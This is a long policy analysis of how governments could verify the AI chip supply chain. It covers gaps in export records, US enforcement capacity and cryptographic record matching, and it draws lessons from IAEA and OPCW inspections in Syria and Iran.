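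Some critics think chip companies could learn a lot more if they tried. In *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance*, Schneier, Andrew Kidd and Celine Lee compare them with banks, which employ thousands of compliance staff, and want them to audit their customers' customers. Such audits seem reasonable for a large order from an unfamiliar designer. But a bank can watch money move through an account for years, whereas a foundry usually can't follow a chip after delivery. Compliance also fails at banks, including one the essay cites that was heavily penalised.

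### Why the records have gaps

**Hidden owners.** A company record normally contains the name that the buyer gave. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 notes that one defendant was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro. If the charges are true, an audit of the company's customer list would have found plausible buyers, and at least one senior person who knew where the servers were going would have had a reason to vouch for them.

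In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by listed organisations. It then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A separate licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026, even for buyers in places such as Singapore or Malaysia (National Law Review, *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, 2026). An exporter therefore has to trace ownership, but it can't force a foreign buyer to name its shareholders and can only refuse the sale.

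**Resale.** An honest first buyer may sell its chips a year later. The buyer and seller in that second sale may have the only records of it, and may have no duty to tell the designer. Even for the first sale, it can be hard to tell where the chips went. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore, although under 2% came from products shipped there, because many customers handle their invoices in Singapore and take delivery elsewhere.

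**Customs codes.** Most countries classify goods with the same six-digit international codes. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers, so it can include both a packaged AI processor and a one-dollar controller for a washing machine. Mounting the processor on a board moves it to a code for computer parts or units, and installing the board in a server moves it to another. At each stage, the code also covers ordinary goods.

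US export filings also require a separate, much more informative control number for many restricted items. But a chip can travel from a Taiwanese fab to a server factory in Malaysia without entering the United States. Analysts can look for unusually high values per kilogram, though this works only if the declaration is honest. Customs offices have no record of a chip that a Chinese fab makes for a Chinese data centre.

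**Trade secrets.** Order volumes would be even more useful to a competitor than to an inspector. Nvidia's wafer orders would give AMD a good idea of its rival's plans. A foundry's yields are also sensitive because they affect what it can charge. Samsung is an especially awkward case because it competes with some of the companies whose chips it makes. A foundry may well give its own government a figure that it would refuse to give another government, particularly one that subsidises a competing foundry.

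**Blocking laws.** China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Under rules from 2021, Chinese companies may also seek compensation if a multinational harms them by obeying certain foreign laws. TSMC, which runs a fab in Nanjing, lists this risk in its annual report. It could be sued in China for handing over a record that another country would penalise it for withholding. Allies have restrictions too. South Korea, for example, controls the export of designated core technologies, including some chip processes.

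The United States can put pressure on governments as well as companies. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS may consider import restrictions or new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). That may persuade a country that depends on American trade, but it seems unlikely to persuade China to open its own fabs' records.

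### What happened when governments asked

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chip producers and buyers for information about supply and demand. The department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major producer. Anyone could respond, so there is no list of invited companies from which to calculate a response rate.

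Answering was voluntary, and some companies withheld information. *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* (Shepardson, 2022) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying that officials "in a few instances didn't really get what we needed" and would go company by company. The department said it was pursuing companies that had not replied and companies whose replies were less detailed than their peers', but it did not name them in the published results.

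Officials still learned useful things about the shortage. The median stock of the chips that buyers found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. The main bottleneck was fab capacity, and the department could identify particular kinds of chips in short supply, many of them on old nodes such as 40 and 90 nm. It also found that producers often lacked a clear picture of demand and that buyers didn't always know where their chips came from.

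This is encouraging about aggregate figures but only weak evidence about detecting illicit chips. Most companies wanted the shortage to end, so they had a reason to help. A company that had made unreported chips would have a reason not to, and its answer wouldn't be visible in a median anyway. Commerce has continued to survey industries, but the two surveys that BIS reports starting in fiscal 2025 covered munitions and chemicals for medicines.

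Newer disclosure duties, such as the foundry rule's quarterly reports, are tied to sales, which gives companies a better reason to comply. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register made exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China eligible for case-by-case licences. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that the buyer has adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the product's performance. The test could catch a false specification, but it would not detect a chip whose maker never applied for a licence.

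The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring a supplier to obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries own or control any of them. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a restricted use. The restriction starts when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to such companies, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. This approach is clever because foreign operators who don't answer become risky to supply, so BIS doesn't have to compel them.

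The rule also gives BIS regular data on chip exports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but those for US-headquartered recipients are exempt if the exporter reports them to BIS monthly. BIS should therefore receive either an application or a report for most covered exports to those five countries. It is too early to know how complete or accurate the reports will be.

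### How much BIS can check abroad

BIS tests some records with end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine and still has the goods. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* notes that a failed check can also limit the exporter's ability to ship, so the exporter has a reason to choose cooperative customers.

In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. In 2024, its overseas officers did just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to the text of a bill on Congress.wiki. These figures cover everything BIS controls, including aircraft parts and firearms, and BIS doesn't give a separate number for AI chips.

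The staff is small for this job. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the number of export control officers abroad at 12 in June 2025, and these officers did about 88% of that year's checks. If their number stayed near 12 all year, each officer averaged roughly 135 checks, or more than two a week, while covering several countries. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) gives the latest figures and the administration's request to Congress. Kessler runs BIS, so he has reason to stress the shortage, but the numbers are still low.

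| | July 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Agents in the United States are busy too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) gives an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. New positions would help only after BIS hired and trained people for them, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes significant staff turnover since early 2025.

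More visits wouldn't fix how BIS handles the records it collects. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Analysts searched millions of shipping records by hand to choose their targets because the software couldn't merge data from different sources. One analyst looked at transactions up to 12 months old, while another looked back as far as 5 years. Overall, BIS checked less than 1% of the items exported each year.

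Of the 676 checks in the audit period, 544 were favourable, 38 were unfavourable, and officers couldn't complete or resolve the other 94. Analysts had chosen these shipments because they looked risky, so the results don't measure how common diversion is. More worryingly, seven of the unfavourable checks had no investigative lead attached. In one unresolved case, a Hong Kong company ignored BIS's request and turned out to have no premises there. The officer recommended putting it on a public warning list, but nobody nominated it.

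The auditors also reviewed the files of 157 checks and found that in 111 of them, staff had left shipping records or other evidence out of the main case system. BIS accepted four of the audit's six recommendations and may have improved since 2023. But if it still struggles to combine its own shipping data, it would struggle even more to detect illicit chips by combining wafer counts from Taiwan, memory sales from South Korea and packaging records from Malaysia.

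### Sharing less data, more safely

The simplest way to make company records easier to combine is to use a common identifier. Many chips already carry an ECID, and server makers put serial numbers on their products, but companies keep these in separate databases and no shared international register exists. An inspector may therefore have to ask three companies to translate between three numbering systems.

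A neutral body could collect the records so that companies wouldn't have to show them to competitors or foreign governments. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry organisation, already collects sales figures from its members and publishes totals. The neutral verification authorities that Ilhan and colleagues propose would need much more sensitive data. They would hold records of nearly the whole AI chip trade, which spies would badly want, so they should probably keep as little raw data as possible.

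A cryptographic commitment, such as the Merkle tree proposed for TSMC's archive, would let a company reveal individual records later and show that it had not changed them since making the commitment. No foundry appears to publish such a commitment. Inspectors could combine commitments with private set intersection, which finds the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether any dies that a foundry reported as scrap turned up at a packager. The two companies agree on a function H that turns each ECID into a number. They use remainders after division by a large prime for all the arithmetic, which makes the powers below very hard to reverse.

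1. The foundry picks a secret number a, and the packager picks a secret number b.
2. For each scrapped die x, the foundry sends the packager H(x)ᵃ. The packager raises it to the power b and sends the inspector H(x)ᵃᵇ.
3. For each packaged die y, the packager sends the foundry H(y)ᵇ. The foundry raises it to the power a and sends the inspector H(y)ᵃᵇ.
4. Both companies shuffle the lists before passing them on. The inspector looks for values that appear in both, which in practice happens only when x and y are the same die.

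The inspector learns the length of each list and the number of matches, but not the ECIDs. If there are no matches, the companies disclose nothing else. If there are 40, the inspector can order the companies to identify those 40 dies and explain the matches.

Like the Merkle tree, this method can't ensure that the original lists are true, but a foundry that commits to its scrap list beforehand can't tailor it to the comparison. One company could also scramble the other's entries, so the inspector should plant a few known matches to check that the comparison works. Technology companies use related methods to check whether a customer's password appears in a list of stolen ones. Nobody appears to use such methods for chip records yet, and the harder part would be persuading the companies to record the same identifier.

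The US Treasury's sanctions programme already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the government collects. If a fine as large as the one on Applied Materials qualified, the informant would get between $25 million and $76 million. Rewards complement the cryptographic tools because an insider may know that an entry was false from the start. They are less useful where the informant's family lives under the government that ordered the falsification.

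### What a perfect record would miss

Suppose all these remedies worked, and inspectors could trace each of two million chips from a declared fab to a known data centre. A state could still have an undeclared fab that used domestic machines, bought memory from a domestic supplier and sent its chips to a secret data centre. That fab could make 100,000 chips without changing any entry in the inspectors' records, so perfectly balanced records would be no evidence that it didn't exist.

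China already has parts of such a supply chain, including those used to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, but that chip is a phone processor and doesn't need HBM.

Complete records would still help wherever the hidden supply chain connected to the legitimate one. If the hidden fab bought foreign HBM, for example, those stacks would be unaccounted for. Complete records would also make a chip of unknown origin far more incriminating, because inspectors could rule out that it was an old, lawful chip someone had resold.

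## Judging a suspicion and combining the evidence

A chip with no registered ECID, or an order that doesn't fit the customer's description, only raises an alert. A finding is an authority's conclusion that someone broke the rules. BIS already makes findings about export violations, but no authority yet makes them about missing governance features or undeclared fabs, so the closest experience comes from nuclear and chemical arms control.

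### Why most alerts are false

Illicit orders are presumably rare, so even a good screen would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose foundries receive 10,000 tape-outs in a year and 5 of them are illicit. A screen flags 90% of the illicit orders and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

illicit orders flagged = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

honest orders flagged = 9,995 × 0.02 = 199.9

The authority would have about 204 flagged orders, of which only 4 or 5 would be illicit. If it punished every flagged customer, it would be wrong about 98% of the time.

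A second check changes this a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The table assumes that all checks have the same error rates and that the authority keeps only the orders every check flags.

| Checks that flag the order | Illicit orders left | Honest orders left | Chance that a remaining order is illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 199.9 | 2% |
| Two | 4.1 | 4.0 | 50% |
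| Three | 3.6 | 0.1 | 98% |

The price is that more illicit orders escape. One check misses 10% of them, and a rule that requires three flags misses 27%.

The improvement depends on the two checks making independent errors. If the first looks for large dies and the second for high transistor counts, both will flag an honest maker of big network chips. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the honest orders that the first one flagged, about 100 honest orders would remain beside the 4 illicit ones, and each remaining order would have only a 4% chance of being illicit. Checking who owns the customer would be a better second check, because an honest company's ownership has little to do with the size of its chips.

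These error rates are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for chip orders. Ansari similarly found that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training through power monitoring. The number of illicit orders is also a guess. If there were 50 instead of 5, 18% of the first screen's flags would be correct.

### From an alert to a finding

Suppose a foundry reports an order for a 600 mm² die. The customer, a little-known company in an allied country, says the die is a network switch, but the packager expects to add HBM.

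The authority should secure the evidence before it questions the customer. It could order the foundry to keep the layout file, the photomasks, the test logs and some dies from every wafer. It should also hash the records so it can detect later edits, and log everyone who handles the dies.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, had to preserve evidence from a distance in Syria. In August 2025, experts from the former Assad government described a site with undeclared items, but it was too dangerous to visit. The OPCW told the Syrian authorities to safeguard the items where they were, and did not receive the information it needed for a safe visit until the following January (OPCW, 2026).

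Next, the authority should ask for an innocent explanation. Some network chips, for example, use HBM to hold data waiting to be sent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a state that receives a request for clarification has 10 days to answer the doubt and explain how its answer resolves the matter. Requiring that explanation is useful for chips too, because it pushes the customer towards testable claims. If the customer says the chip is for a network switch, the chip should have many fast network connections and relatively few arithmetic units, and some equipment maker should be planning to use it.

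The authority can then check the customer's account by requesting independent records from other companies, such as the memory supplier and the supposed equipment maker. If those records contradict the customer, the authority can send dies to a laboratory.

At least two laboratories should analyze the chips. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, inspectors divide a chemical sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and keep five in case the sample needs outside analysis. At least two independent laboratories do that analysis. Several dies from the same wafer could serve as portions, and the customer could have its own share tested. Neither laboratory should know the other's result. A second laboratory protects against mistakes in the analysis, but both would be wrong if someone had swapped the dies before they arrived.

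An inspection comes late in this sequence because it is intrusive and needs a specific aim. Here, inspectors might visit the packager to count the dies and memory stacks and see where the finished chips go.

How much evidence the authority needs should depend on what it plans to do. Pausing all 204 flagged orders for 10 days would annoy about 200 honest customers but do most of them little lasting harm. An even chance of guilt might justify an inspection, but it would be far too low to justify a fine or a public accusation.

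### Two suspicions in Syria

The IAEA investigated two suspicions in Syria at the same time, and they ended differently. The first concerned a building at Dair Alzour that Israel bombed in September 2007. The IAEA did not receive the allegation that it was a nuclear reactor until 2008, by which time Syria had removed equipment, demolished what was left and buried it. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008. Syria said the building had been a military site unrelated to nuclear work, and then refused further access.

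The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) combines the evidence that remained after the bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria. Satellite images showed that the building was about the same size as a known North Korean reactor. Pipes ran from the river to the building and back, and the pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian water plant, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing. Soil samples contained processed uranium. Syria claimed the uranium came from Israeli missiles, but this was unlikely.

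Syria's atomic energy commission also bought large quantities of barite between 2002 and 2006, and stopped the remaining deliveries after the bombing. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave a different use. The IAEA concluded only that it could not exclude a plan to use the barite as shielding in nuclear facilities. That caution was right, because the conflict showed that at least one account was incomplete but didn't establish the real use. A foundry customer that gave two different purposes for a chip would likewise deserve further questions, but not an automatic penalty.

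No single piece of evidence settled the case. The steel particles found at the site were consistent with a reactor, but that kind of steel also had other uses. But the evidence came from satellites, samples, foreign governments and trade documents, and Syria's explanation fitted little of it. The IAEA judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It noted that absolute proof of compliance or violation is impossible and that inspectors have to draw reasonable inferences. It gave no assessment of three other suspect locations because it had too little information.

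The second suspicion began when inspectors found unexpected uranium particles at a small research reactor in 2008 and 2009. Syria blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but further samples didn't support either explanation. Syria then admitted to unreported experiments with uranium from a plant at Homs. Inspectors took samples there in April 2011, found the results "not inconsistent" with the new account, and the IAEA returned the matter to routine inspection. Syria's first explanation had been false and it had broken its reporting duties, but inspectors could still close the question by testing its later explanation.

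The Dair Alzour case stayed open until after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024. *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) reports that the new authorities led inspectors to key sites, including one whose location remains undisclosed. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA then established that the old government had failed to report a reactor, a fuel plant and a fuel store. The IAEA also confirmed that about 73 tonnes of uranium metal were present, most of it in fuel rods. The inference from 2011 was correct, but the fuel had been outside IAEA oversight all that time.

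### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets one state demand a prompt visit to a suspicious site in another, even an undeclared one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-developed version. The requesting state explains its concern, and the inspected state is notified at least 12 hours before the team reaches its border. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither state may vote. This makes it hard for the inspected state's allies to block a visit.

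The inspected state must provide access to establish the relevant facts, but it may protect unrelated secrets. For instance, a fab could cover a machine's settings while inspectors counted wafers. The final report must describe how much access and cooperation the team received. The Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. A state that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs. A similar rule for fabs could discourage a government from using inspections to spy on a competitor.

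The power to request a challenge inspection is strong on paper, but the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records no requests since the treaty took effect in 1997. States have asked for other kinds of investigation, including in Syria and the United Kingdom. The OPCW (2025) told its members that its staff can't start an investigation on their own, so a state has to be willing to make the accusation and accept the diplomatic consequences.

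Missing practical details could also delay a visit. By May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not named an entry point for inspectors, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. A chip agreement should settle these details in advance, because a fab could move a lot of wafers during a delay.

Nuclear inspectors have more practice with undeclared sites. Baker explains that they receive tips from national intelligence agencies, combine them with their own information and then investigate. They investigate much more often in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes visits to undeclared sites politically easier. A chip inspectorate might do better with frequent, fairly ordinary visits than with a drastic power that governments are reluctant to use.

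### When several checks fail together

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose an inspectorate has a 60% chance of detecting a violation through site inspections, 50% through company records and 40% through satellites and foreign sales data. If the three are independent, the violation escapes only when all of them miss it:

1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.88

The combined chance is 88%. Wasil and colleagues compare such a system to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another.

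The extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 2% of the 9,995 honest orders in the earlier example, and the authority looks at every order with at least one flag, it will have to clear 588 honest orders instead of 200. It makes sense to let a flag from any one check prompt a question, but to require flags from several checks before making a finding.

The bigger problem is that the checks may fail together. A corrupt official who approves designs and also certifies keys could let a bad chip through both checks. If inspectors use the same database to look up ECIDs, verify certificates and add up a fab's output, one false entry could satisfy all three. If there is a 20% chance that something disables every check at once, the combined chance of detection falls from 88% to 70%. Adding a fourth check with a 30% chance of success would raise it only to 73% if the same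 failure could disable that check too. Halving the chance of the shared failure instead would raise it to 79%.

Dependence on a state's cooperation is another shared weakness. In the example, inspections and domestic company records both require it. If the state stopped cooperating, the inspectorate would have only satellites and foreign sales data, which together give a 40% chance of detection.

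Something like this has happened in Iran, where inspectors have not returned to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% before the attacks. It is unclear how much remains, and in September 2026 Murphy reported that the agency had been unable to track the material for more than a year. Weighing, seals and cameras are different methods, but they all require access to the sites.

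Baker found that nuclear inspections before the 1990s concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite those inspections. More inspections at declared fabs would have the same blind spot for undeclared fabs.

Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by whose cooperation they need. A government can use satellites, informants and customs data alone. Inspections require the suspect state's permission, and location tracking requires prior agreement on chip hardware. A sensible system would include some methods from each group and assign them to different staff with separate records. Wasil and colleagues also recommend exercises in which a team tries to evade the system. These would be a good way to measure whether the checks fail independently, which is very hard to judge without testing.

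### Whether a finding comes in time

The 88% figure doesn't show when the detection happens. If the 60% check gives its result at tape-out, the 50% check at delivery and the 40% check a year later, the chance of detecting the violation is 60% before anyone makes the chips, 80% by delivery, and 88% only a year after that. Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be early as well as reliable, and they define early as before a state has gained a meaningful advantage.

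The first chips would reach the customer about six months after tape-out, allowing one month for the photomasks, three for wafer processing and two for testing and packaging. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the 10-day deadline, which comes from the chemical treaty.

| Check | Can start | Time needed | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor estimate from die area | Tape-out | Hours | All production |
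| Questions to the customer | Tape-out | 10 days or more | All production, if the foundry waits |
| Independent design review | Tape-out | Weeks to months | All production, if approval is compulsory |
| Quarterly sales reports | End of the quarter | Weeks | Later shipments |
| Functional test | First packaged chips, month 5 or 6 | Days | Nearly all deliveries |
| Detailed imaging of the die | First finished wafers, month 4 | Months | Later batches |
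| Teardown of a product on sale | After delivery | Weeks | Later batches, if any |

A slow check can prevent a violation only if production has to wait for it. A foundry can hold the masks during a design review, but it would be expensive to hold every finished wafer for months while a laboratory photographed a few dies.

A late finding is still valuable if production is continuing. Suppose a customer receives chips from 1,000 wafers a month, each with 63 dies the size of an H100, and 60% of the dies work. The customer would get about 38,000 chips a month and would have 100,000, the top of Baker's range for a serious violation, in under three months. But the authority could still seize the chips in the fab or at the packager, which at any time would amount to another five months' output, or about 190,000 chips.

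Once the customer has received its full order, the finding mainly supports a penalty. This was true in the Sophgo case, where TSMC had probably made most of the dies before anyone recognised one. A government might recover some chips within its own territory. If data centres were allowed to run only certified chips, it could also withdraw the chips' certificates, though this would have no effect at a secret site.

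Investigations of states tend to be much slower. The IAEA took environmental samples in Syria in 2024 and reported the results in September 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*, 2025). An illicit chip order could go from tape-out to delivery in half that time. Investigators have longer to find an undeclared fab, since it takes years to build and equip. Even if they found it after it opened, they could still prevent most of its lifetime output.

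### When the suspect is a company or a state

A government has the most power over a company in its own territory. It can search the premises, seize chips and compel witnesses, and a court can review its conclusions. In the United States, BIS has to show that a violation is more likely than not to impose a civil penalty in a contested case, while prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction. The same evidence could therefore support a fine but not a prison sentence.

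The government may have no way to enter a foreign company's building or question its staff, but it can cut off trade on less evidence. BIS can add a company to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Listing is quick, which suits cases where waiting for proof would put the chips out of reach. It also makes mistakes more likely, and an innocent company could lose its suppliers long before it cleared its name. BIS could reduce the harm by pausing the suspicious order first and listing the company only if it fails to give a credible explanation.

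A state can refuse entry to everyone, and no court can send in the police. The decision is also partly political. The IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations in 2011 and reported it to the UN Security Council, but Syria still didn't open the sites. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the board closed the case by consensus in September 2026.

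Refusing access is evidence, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Syria argued that military sites were outside its agreement, and the IAEA replied that the agreement contained no such exception. A state with an ordinary military chip plant might also refuse in order to protect its secrets. The inspectorate could first ask for limited access, perhaps to count the lithography machines without seeing any designs. If the state refused even that, an innocent explanation would become less likely, though inspectors still couldn't tell whether the plant made covered chips.
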